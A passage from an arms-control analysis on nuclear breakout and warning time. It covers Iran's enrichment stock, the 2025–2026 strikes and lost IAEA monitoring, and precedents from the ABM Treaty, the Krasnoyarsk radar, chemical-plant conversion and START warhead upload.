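The breakout figure became much less useful once Iran had a large stock enriched to 60 per cent. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg, enough for ten bombs at 42 kg each, and each bomb's worth needed only another 126 SWU of enrichment. Matthew Sharp's *Coming Up Short*, a simplified model of Iranian breakout, assumes cascades of 170 machines and about 6 SWU a year for each of Iran's newer centrifuges. Four such cascades would produce enough material for a bomb every eleven days. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Detecting and Blocking Iran's Nuclear Breakout* estimated that Iran could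 have eight warheads in half a year if it made the other components at the same time. That assumes much faster Iranian engineering than the American estimates do, but enrichment would not have been the obstacle.

### Capacity and intention

Breakout time measures a country's capability, and it has been a poor predictor of Iran's actions. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, pointed out during the negotiations that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran rushing to build a bomb. After the American withdrawal, *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, noted that Iran had spent twelve years between several months and two years from breaking out without deciding to do it. Iran later spent more than three years within about two weeks of having enough material for a bomb. Japan has also built no bombs, despite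 having had enough plutonium for thousands.

Lilienthal's consultants proposed warning time because intentions are hard to see and can change. Iran's may have begun to change in 2024. Eric Brewer, in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), describes how Israel crippled Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah that year and destroyed Iran's best air defences. From about March, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a bomb. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly exploring a crude device. American officials did not regard this as a decision to build one, but they no longer said, as they had for years, that Iran was not doing the key work.

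FPRI went further and argued that extra time might not help at all. Iran's leaders might be more afraid to start a breakout if they expected it to leave Washington no option but to bomb at once than if they expected a year of bargaining. Iran's restraint after 2022 fits this argument, but it also fits the view that Iran wanted only the option of building a bomb. The public record isn't enough to tell which is right.

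### Hidden plants

The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones, because a government that wants a bomb has little reason to make the material in front of inspectors.

Limits on declared plants still hinder a covert programme, because the number of centrifuges a hidden plant needs depends on how enriched its uranium already is. To make one bomb's worth in a year from natural uranium, Iran would need about 6,000 IR-1s, or about 900 of the newer machines at 6 SWU each. If it started with uranium at 60 per cent, it would need 21 of the newer machines, though the real number would be somewhat higher because so few machines make an awkward cascade. A hall for 6,000 centrifuges is hard to build and supply in secret, whereas two dozen would fit in a workshop.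 The 2015 agreement made the covert route much longer by keeping the declared stock small and at 3.67 per cent, but the one-year breakout figure did not reflect this.

Analysts risk seeing hidden plants where there are none. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) recalls that American analysts extrapolated from very little data and wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes after the Gulf War. He argues that when Iran hid work in the past, it was often because the work had barely begun or was going badly. Iraq hid most of its programme in the 1980s, but after ten years and a billion dollars it had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has published evidence of covert enrichment in Iran.

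FPRI drew attention to a route between the open and the covert one. Foreign air forces could easily destroy Natanz once Iran broke the rules there, so Iran would do better to move its centrifuges into the mountain at Fordow and keep enriching there during the bombing. On this view, the time Iran needed to restart Fordow mattered most, because the breakout time would hardly matter after that. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged both Fordow and Natanz, so Fordow was less well protected than FPRI had feared. But according to Brewer, Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium survived in tunnels at Isfahan that American bombs could not reach.

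### How exact is the figure?

A breakout figure such as "twelve months" is an estimate, and experts have disagreed widely even about simple cases. FPRI's article cites two estimates of how long Fordow would take to produce enough material for a bomb with 3,000 IR-1s and only natural uranium. Albright's group expected it to take about a year, and two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists expected four. The formula gives two years at 0.9 SWU per machine. Estimates vary even more when they include weaponisation. The journalist Yonah Jeremy Bob, in *Ex-intel, atomic chiefs*, found that American and Israeli estimates of Iran's time to a weapon ranged from three months to two years at a single point in time.

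Estimates of how much uranium a bomb needs also vary. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) suggested that a country at Iran's technical level might need only 4 to 9 kg of uranium-235, far below the IAEA's 25 kg. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), by JINSA, an American group close to Israel's defence establishment, used 16 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium per bomb, while the IAEA's figure is equivalent to 27.8 kg at that enrichment. JINSA's figure therefore gives about 1.7 times as many bombs from the same stock.

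Hymans argues that the estimates are consistently too early. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli forecasts were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and when that year passed the forecasters moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. He blames them for counting machines and ignoring management. The seven countries that started bomb projects before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid. He was given 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first run.

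His evidence on how long whole projects take is good, but it rests on only three recent successes and is less useful for judging a country that has finished the slowest part. In 2012 he was reassured that Iran had needed 25 years to reach 20 per cent enrichment, but about a decade later Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

The best defence of breakout time is that it could show negotiators which offer was better even if it was not an accurate forecast. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks. Negotiators had to compare packages that traded centrifuges against uranium stocks, and a wrong assumption about the IR-1 centrifuge would have distorted every package in much the same way. The trouble began when politicians promised the public a one-year breakout time, which treated the estimate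 as a forecast.

### From a year to a week

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the American Director of National Intelligence, still put Iran's breakout time at about twelve months. From May 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits one at a time. It told the IAEA about each step beforehand and promised to reverse them all in return for sanctions relief. Because the other governments treated breakout time as the measure of danger, Iran could put pressure on them by shortening it.

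By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, more than enough for one bomb after further enrichment. It was running over 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred more advanced ones. Davenport reported breakout estimates of three to six months. The formula gives about four months for the IR-1s alone, if the stock averages 3.67 per cent. Iran then enriched uranium to 20 and later 60 per cent, and the breakout time fell sharply.

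| Date | Source of the estimate | Time to one bomb's worth of material |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Dan Coats | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | Range reported by Davenport | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2022 | State Department official | As little as one week |
| September 2023 | Institute for Science and International Security | 12 days |
| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, Secretary of State | One or two weeks |
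| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than one week |

The 2023 figure comes from The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023), which also reported the institute's warning that inspectors might not notice promptly if Iran delayed their access.

Once breakout time had fallen to a week or two, the figure was of little further use to governments, because no diplomatic response has ever worked that fast. State Department officials said that returning to the old agreement's limits would not restore the one-year breakout time, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. The agreement's "snapback" provision, meant to make the response quick, brought back UN sanctions only in 2025, about six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

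### The strikes and the end of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States then struck Fordow, Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan. After the twelve-day campaign, President Trump declared the main enrichment plants "obliterated".

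Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), parliament cited the risk to Iran's sites and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran has since let inspectors into the power reactor at Bushehr, which the strikes did not hit, but not into any of the bombed plants.

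The two allies attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Trump's stated aims, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026), included preventing an Iranian bomb and destroying the country's missile industry. The intense fighting wound down in April. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and they set a 60-day period to negotiate the remaining issues. By 30 July, JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) described the framework as defunct.

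On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The vote came almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because both can veto it. Iran's ambassador replied that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider deal.

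The IAEA's next report, dated 13 November, recorded no progress. Inspectors could not verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that inspectors did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack. On 23 November, Gulf News' *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* reported that Trump was prepared to wait until the new year to decide on further strikes.

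### Why nobody can calculate a breakout time now

Inspectors measure a cylinder of uranium once and seal it. Cameras and records then account for every movement, so the measurement remains valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If the cameras stop recording and nobody checks the seals for long enough, the last measurement shows only what the country used to have, and the agency can restore its knowledge only by finding the material and measuring it again. The IAEA's guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched uranium, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it could not conclude that no material had been diverted, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

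The breakout formula depends on how much uranium Iran can reach, how far it is enriched, and how many working centrifuges of each type there are. All of these are now unknown. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment that 265 to 287 kg of the 60 per cent uranium is buried at Isfahan and perhaps 80 kg is at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. But most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence reportedly thinks Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. Outsiders have known even less about the centrifuges, because in 2021 the IAEA largely lost its ability to monitor the factories that make them.

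Using Sharp's figures for a cascade, the formula gives very different answers depending on what survived.

| | Four working cascades | One working cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Iran can reach its 60% uranium | 11 days | 6½ weeks |
| Iran has only natural uranium | 16 months | 5 years |

If no cascade survived, breakout time depends on how fast Iran can build new ones, which is also unknown. A range from eleven days to more than five years is too wide for planning a response. Taking the midpoint as an estimate would be wrong, because nobody has grounds for saying how likely each case is.

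The warning time is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on when the conversion began. While inspectors were watching the stock, they could date the first step of any conversion to within days. Now Iran could have moved some cylinders months ago, and the detection delay would still be growing. Satellites and spies provide some coverage, and Isfahan is under constant surveillance. American intelligence said in 2024 that it could detect an attempt to build a bomb, but inspectors were in the plants almost every day at that time.

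Analysts still publish figures. In May 2026 FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, wrote that the strikes had extended the time to a crude device from about six months to as much as two and a half years. According to *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, American agencies that month still put a usable device nine to twelve months away, as they had after the 2025 strikes. Both sources used the term "breakout time", although their figures included the time to build the weapon. The figures rest on judgements about damage and Iranian skill that inspectors cannot check.

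### Two readings of the strikes

Supporters of the strikes can argue that the short warning time worked, because it prompted two governments to act before a bomb existed. The one-year rule had always depended on the threat of force, as Chin and Lincy pointed out in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (2015). Kerry, unlike Samore, avoided saying so. American and Iranian officials agree that Iran had not resumed enrichment in 2026. Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's atomic energy commission, thinks the strikes delayed the programme substantially, though he said in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage might delay it by no more than another two or three years.

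Israel and the United States attacked Iran before any breakout had begun. If a country can break out in less than a week, a government that waits for the first step can't stop it in time. It must either rely on detecting the later work on the weapon or strike before a breakout begins. Israel chose to strike in June 2025, and Iran's weaponisation research in 2024 and 2025 was a major reason. There was little evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American intelligence judged in 2025 that it was not building one, and Grossi later said that the IAEA had seen no sign of a structured weapons programme that June. The 2026 war is even weaker evidence that warning time prompted the action, because American officials gave several different reasons for it. According to the Arms Control Association, one of those officials made clear that there was no imminent nuclear threat.

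On the opposite reading, Iran's position near the threshold brought on the attack. Brewer concludes that the programme "invited, rather than deterred, strategic attack". The strikes left the most dangerous material in place and ended near-daily inspections. They also made future inspections harder to negotiate, because bombing followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and Iran now accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Hymans offers Iraq as a precedent for what might come next. Saddam Hussein had only vague intentions to build a bomb before Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981. Afterwards he released his best nuclear scientist from house arrest and began a dedicated bomb project. In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, put the chance of an Iranian bomb within three years at 50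 per cent.

The two readings are more compatible than their advocates suggest. Bombing centrifuges lengthens the conversion time, and losing inspectors lengthens the detection delay, so the warning time could have moved either way. Before the strikes, Iran could have made a bomb's worth of material within a week, and inspectors would likely have noticed in a day or two. If it now needs nine months at a hidden site and foreign intelligence notices after six, the warning has grown from days to three months. If Iran has a single working cascade and nobody notices it for seven weeks, governments would get no warning before it had made the material. The strikes replaced a short but reliable warning with one of unknown length. They also have to be repeated, because Iran can rebuild its plants, and the inspectors' knowledge gets harder to recover each month.

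### Zero enrichment and zero stock

In 2026, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a stricter formula than the one of 2015. Iran would enrich no uranium for some years and keep no enriched uranium. Sharp calculates that this would give six or seven months of warning, though its strictness suggests much more than a year.

Sharp's model first reproduces the old agreement. Iran starts with 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent and about 5,000 SWU a year of working capacity, and adds two cascades of old machines a month. It needs seven months to collect the 1,000 kg of reactor-grade uranium that the model assumes are needed for one bomb, and nearly two more to enrich it to 90 per cent. The time spent rearranging the machines brings the total to about a year. Sharp then changes only the speed at which Iran adds capacity. In 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, and its newer centrifuges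 do about 6 SWU a year each. With the old limits and this new speed, the total drops to four or five months. Removing every installed centrifuge and all the enriched uranium adds only about two months to that.

This happens because each month's work adds

**6 × 170 × 6 = 6,120 SWU a year,**

which is more than the whole permitted plant at Natanz produced under the 2015 agreement. A deal can't leave Iran with fewer than zero centrifuges, so limits on what it has installed can't make up for how quickly it can now install more. Sharp calls the model a cartoon, and it may even be too generous. If each cascade starts work as soon as it is in place, the formula gives about four and a half months. On the other hand, Iran may have been drawing on stored machines in 2025, and the bombing has damaged its factories.

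By the same arithmetic, Iran, starting from nothing, would need a year to produce a bomb's worth of material only if it could add no more than about 890 SWU of annual capacity each month, slightly less than one cascade. A new agreement would therefore have to limit the supply of centrifuges by finding and destroying the stored ones and putting inspectors back in the factories. Sharp hoped negotiators were discussing such measures but had seen no sign of them in the leaked terms.

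A ban on enrichment has an advantage that breakout time doesn't measure. Under the 2015 rules, Iran could lawfully run thousands of centrifuges, and inspectors had to measure their output. Under a ban, any enrichment is a violation, just as any national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. A violation would be clear sooner and harder to dispute, so more of the six months would be warning time. A ban also avoids a precedent that worried Chin and Lincy, who thought other countries might demand their own enrichment plants as long as they stayed a year from a bomb. The Washington Institute prefers no enrichment for the length of any deal. If Iran refuses, it would accept low-level enrichment under continuous supervision, with stocks far below the amount needed for a bomb.

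Zero stock is the harder half to verify. Inspectors would have to find the 440.9 kg of uranium, some of it perhaps under collapsed tunnels, and show that the amount they recovered matched Iran's prewar stock. If a tenth were missing, about 44 kg, they might never know whether it had leaked into the rubble or been moved elsewhere. That would be enough for one bomb after six or seven weeks of enrichment in a single hidden cascade.

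## Treaties that limit the slowest part to build or the ease of turning back

The part that takes longest to build determines how quickly a state can break out, so a new deal with Iran would have to limit its supply of centrifuges. Arms control negotiators call such a part a long-lead item. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted one such item, the large radars that a nationwide missile defence would need. Other technologies have no part that is both slow to build and easy to see. For chemical plants, missiles and bombers, negotiators instead tried to ensure that turning a disarmed system back into a weapon would be slow or conspicuous, with mixed results.

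### Radars and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack. If one learned to shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, therefore banned nationwide defences. Each country could defend two small areas (a protocol cut this to one in 1974) with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each, far too few to stop an attack by thousands of warheads.

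A cap on interceptors alone would not have been enough, because a country could make extra ones in a factory, hide them and deploy them quickly. But interceptors need radars to find and track their targets. The most useful kind, the phased array, steers its beam electronically and can track many warheads at once. A large one fills a building many storeys high and takes years to construct, during which satellites can see it. Even with a thousand hidden interceptors, a country without such radars would need years to build a working defence.

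The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, written in 1971 for the interagency group that worked out American negotiating positions, calls radars "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion" of missile defences. In September 1988 two senior State Department advisers, Nitze and Timbie, wrote in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that both sides had recognised large radars as the "long lead time items" and had limited them for that reason. Nitze had helped to negotiate the treaty, but by 1988 this reading also suited him in a dispute with Moscow, so the 1971 paper is better evidence, though only of American thinking.

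The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* contains the treaty's text and an official commentary. Several of the treaty's rules kept the warning time long.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Around the capital, ABM radars only inside six complexes, each at most 3 km across | The legal site can't grow into a regional defence |
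| Around a missile field, two large ABM radars and 18 smaller ones | The same |
| New early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward | The radar sees an attack coming but can't follow warheads over the interior |
| No other large phased arrays, except to track objects in space or monitor compliance | A country can't build ABM radars under another name |
| No mobile ABM systems | A country can't prepare a defence that needs little visible building work |

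To make "large" exact, the two sides agreed on a measure of a radar's potential:

**potential = average power in watts × antenna area in square metres.**

The limit was three million watt-square metres, calculated by multiplying a radar's average emitted power by its antenna area. A radar that emits 30 kilowatts on average through a 100-square-metre antenna is exactly at the limit. The Americans had first proposed one million.

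The treaty provided for no inspectors, so each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything. The two countries discussed suspicious activity in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

### Keeping air defences out of the role

The Soviet Union had a large force of anti-aircraft missiles deployed across the country. If its engineers could have upgraded them to hit nuclear warheads, the interceptors for a nationwide missile defence would already have been in place. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore banned the United States and the Soviet Union from giving air-defence missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode".

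Outsiders can often observe a missile test, even though they can't see what the missile is capable of. No general would rely on an aircraft interceptor that had never been tested against a target as fast as a long-range warhead. The ban on such tests therefore meant that a country still had a slow and visible step to complete before it could turn an air defence into a missile defence.

A case under the rule arose in 1973 and 1974, when American intelligence noticed a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system running during missile-defence tests at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. The United States raised this in the commission, and the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of testing in an ABM mode. According to an American report that year, the SA-5 would need much more testing, of a noticeably different kind, before it could stop long-range missiles.

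The ban on "capabilities" was vaguer because the treaty did not define them. In the 1980s Washington worried about a newer system, the SA-12, which the Soviets had tested against a missile with a range of about 900 km. That target flew about half as fast as the slowest American strategic missile, so the test was little evidence that the SA-12 could stop strategic missiles. But as defences against short-range missiles improve, they come closer to being able to stop strategic ones, and the treaty did not specify where a legal defence became an illegal one.

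### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union needed an early-warning radar to detect missiles coming from the north-east. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required a site on the edge of the country, such as Norilsk, where the climate was harsh and there was no infrastructure to support construction. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on two former Soviet officials, the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper site near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and prepared a cover story that the radar would track objects in space.

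| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1979 | Construction begins |
| July 1983 | An American satellite detects the radar |
| Autumn 1983 | Washington raises it in the commission |
| September 1987 | A group from the US Congress visits the site |
| October 1987 | Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halts construction |
| September 1989 | Moscow agrees to dismantle the radar without conditions |
| 23 October 1989 | The Soviet foreign minister admits the violation in public |
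| May 1990 | Dismantling is under way |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the structure was already ten storeys high and American analysts expected it to work by 1987. On those figures, this radar's conversion time was about eight years and its detection delay about four, which left about four years of warning. Even a building that large can go unnoticed for years, because satellites reveal a site only if someone points them at it and studies the pictures.

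The forecast was also too early. When the congressional group arrived in 1987, they found empty shells that were still years from operation.

Washington and Moscow argued about the radar's purpose for six years. In 1988 twenty senators wrote to President Reagan that its high power and its position near missile bases suggested it would guide interceptors in battle. But the visitors found that the buildings had ordinary windows, no protection against nuclear blast and an outside power supply, and that the radar's low frequency suited early warning better than precise tracking. When the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave in, he told his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar in a convenient place. Some Soviet officials had privately conceded the violation years before. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, an arms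 control specialist in the party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward.

Even an early-warning radar in the wrong place mattered if it shortened the time needed to build a nationwide defence. In July 1988 Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent him a staff paper on whether to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty (*Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*). Most government experts thought there were grounds for it, because the construction already done "erodes" the warning time before such a defence. On this reasoning, Gorbachev's halt to construction didn't solve the problem, because a country that stops six years into an eight-year job remains two years from a radar for as long as the building stands.

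Nitze and Timbie used the argument to decide what the Soviets had to demolish. They wanted the dismantling to restore the lead time that negotiators had assumed in 1972, so their list included both antennas and the buildings that carried them. The power supply and some support structures might stay. The Soviets had offered that summer to remove the equipment and keep the structure, but that would have left in place much of what took longest to build.

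Meanwhile, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci's *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations* offered Reagan eleven options, including more missiles and an experimental defence system. None met all of the Pentagon's criteria, and Carlucci doubted that Congress would pay for them. His staff had dropped the idea of keeping two old submarines in service because both would run out of fuel in 1989. Political pressure worked instead, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range missiles and Washington refused to conclude one while the radar stood.

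The Soviet Union promised to dismantle the radar six years and two months after its detection, a delay longer than the warning time in the original American forecast. The delay did little harm because a nationwide defence would also have required many more sites and thousands of interceptors.

### When the slow part is legal

The same Pentagon report described a weakness in the treaty that demolishing Krasnoyarsk would not fix. The Soviet Union had built or was building eight other large radars of the same family, all legally placed and facing outward. American intelligence agencies agreed that these could technically support a widespread missile defence, but disagreed about whether Moscow would rely on them. If it did, the part of the defence that takes longest to build was nearly finished, much as most of the enrichment work for a bomb is done once a country has made reactor fuel.

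Warning would then depend on the parts that are faster to build. The Pentagon thought the Soviets could have the first sites of a system it called ABM-X-3 ready about two months after breaking ground. An American report ten years earlier had estimated half a year for a single site and some years for a nationwide network. In 1988 the Pentagon's missile defence office thought a Soviet system with thousands of interceptors would not be ready until after 2000. The fear of "little or no prior warning" was therefore exaggerated for a nationwide defence, though not for a few sites.

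New technology also made large radars less of a bottleneck. By the late 1980s American designers planned to replace some of them with infrared sensors, and a treaty that relies on limiting radars gives less warning once a defence can work without them. Boese's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* recounts that the United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. A year later it still had no nationwide defence in place.

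### Converted chemical weapons plants

Chemical weapons production requires nothing as slow to build as a large radar. A nerve agent factory uses many of the same pumps, vessels and pipes as a pesticide factory, and it doesn't have to be large. When governments agreed to ban these weapons, some wanted to keep their old plants for civilian production, and others wanted to be sure that those plants couldn't easily be converted back.

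The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows conversion as an exception. Article V of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, states the test. A converted plant must be "not more capable of being reconverted into a chemical weapons production facility" than any other civilian plant that doesn't handle Schedule 1 chemicals. (Schedule 1 lists the chemicals that have served mainly as weapons and have little or no peaceful use.)

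The detailed rules turn this comparison into things that inspectors can check:

- The government applies for permission, and the convention's members decide.
- It destroys all specialised equipment, such as the production line that made the agent, machines for filling munitions, custom-built control panels and their spare parts. It may keep standard equipment that any chemical company might own.
- It removes any features of the buildings that an ordinary civilian plant wouldn't have.
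- The head of the OPCW certifies the conversion, and for at least ten years afterwards inspectors may enter at any time, see every area and take samples. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what further checks to make.

A converted plant also may not make or use chemicals listed in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2. Schedule 2 chemicals have some civilian uses but can be used in weapons.

Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. OPCW (2025) reports that by the end of 2023 its head had certified 74 as destroyed and the other 23 as converted. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that five countries converted plants. Inspectors still visit former plants, including two converted ones in Libya in 2024.

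The test is relative, so nobody has to estimate a conversion time. Inspectors can see whether a special reactor is still there, which avoids the kind of argument that negotiators had over the output of Iran's centrifuges. But the rule guarantees no particular amount of warning. If an ordinary pesticide plant could switch to nerve agent in two months (an invented figure), the rule lets a converted weapons plant keep the ability to switch just as fast. It ensures only that a former weapons plant is no easier to convert than an ordinary plant, so warning depends on how closely anyone watches the ordinary plants. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections, 137 of them at plants that don't make the listed chemicals but might be able to produce material for weapons.

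A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that urgently suspects a violation can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block the inspection. No country has ever requested one.

The procedure also relies on governments to declare all their plants, since slow reconversion at declared plants gives no protection against an undeclared one. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW was never able to verify that its declaration was complete, and documented many later uses of chemical weapons in the country.

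### Warhead upload

Many long-range missiles can carry several nuclear warheads on a platform called a bus, which releases each towards its own target. A government can cut its arsenal cheaply by removing some warheads and leaving the missiles in place. If it stores the warheads, it can later put them back, which arms controllers call upload.

The three Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) dealt with this in different ways. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads for its type, regardless of how many it actually carried. The American Minuteman III could hold three warheads and initially counted as three, even with one on board. A country could lower the count by removing warheads, but only by 1,250 in total. If it removed more than two from each missile of a type, it generally had to destroy the old bus and fit one with room for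 fewer warheads. It would then have had to manufacture new buses to reverse the cut, so the rule added a slow step, as the chemical convention does by requiring countries to destroy specialised equipment.

START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It would have let Russia keep 90 silos built for its heaviest missile, the ten-warhead SS-18, but only after Russia had poured five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitted a ring at the top too narrow for an SS-18. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

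New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, the crew opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the covered objects inside. This method was more accurate, but it excluded empty places on the missiles, and the treaty set no rule about old buses. But the treaty did limit launchers and bombers to 800, including those out of service. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this ceiling was meant to stop either side from holding a large reserve for a breakout.

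### Bombers in conventional roles

It is harder to show convincingly that a bomber no longer has a nuclear role, because the same aircraft can drop ordinary bombs. START I allowed each country no more than 75 heavy bombers in non-nuclear roles, including trainers. START II would have let each side exclude up to 100 bombers from the count without physically converting them. These bombers would have had to be kept at separate bases, fly and train only for conventional missions, and differ visibly from nuclear bombers to both satellites and inspectors. Other countries would have watched for a change in how the air force used the aircraft.

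New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not count bombers that could no longer use nuclear weapons. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to remove them from the count. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that these aircraft were incapable of nuclear missions. The two governments had agreed that converted bombers must be unable to use nuclear weapons, but not on what would prove it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, specifies which equipment must be removed.

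### Upload since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States let the treaty lapse without replying. Neither country now has a legal limit on its deployed strategic weapons.

It is uncertain how quickly either country could upload warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate that month that Russia could "very rapidly" take warheads out of storage and mate them to missiles and bombers. She feared that it would start "sprinting away from us in an upload campaign" (Breaking Defense, 2026), but she did not estimate how many weeks or months uploading would take. Analysts in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* expected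 that each side could add "hundreds" of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years.

The American figures show where the hundreds would come from. The United States has 400 Minuteman IIIs in silos, each with one warhead, so filling them all would add

**400 × (3 − 1) = 800 warheads.**

That is an upper limit. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that at least some of the missiles would first need new buses, and that the time and cost are open questions. Submarines would be easier to load. Their Trident II missiles already have buses for several warheads and can hold up to 14, depending on the warhead type, but have often carried fewer. Putting three more on each of a submarine's 20 missiles would add 60 warheads.

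These estimates describe the whole build-up, but the warning time depends on when the other side notices that it has started. A radar takes years to build and stands in the open, and a weapons plant that has lost its special equipment needs replacements that inspectors can look for. A stored warhead, however, is small, and fitting it to a missile that already has a place for it requires no construction. Satellites may photograph a crew opening a silo, but the images can't show how many warheads the crew loads. New START therefore depended on inspectors far more than the ABM Treaty had.

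Those inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. As a result, the US government could conclude only that Russia "may" have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia's offer to keep to the limits for another year explicitly excluded verification, so even if the United States had accepted it, neither side could have counted on noticing the first few dozen extra warheads.

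## Latent arsenals: does a short route back to weapons keep the peace or start a race?

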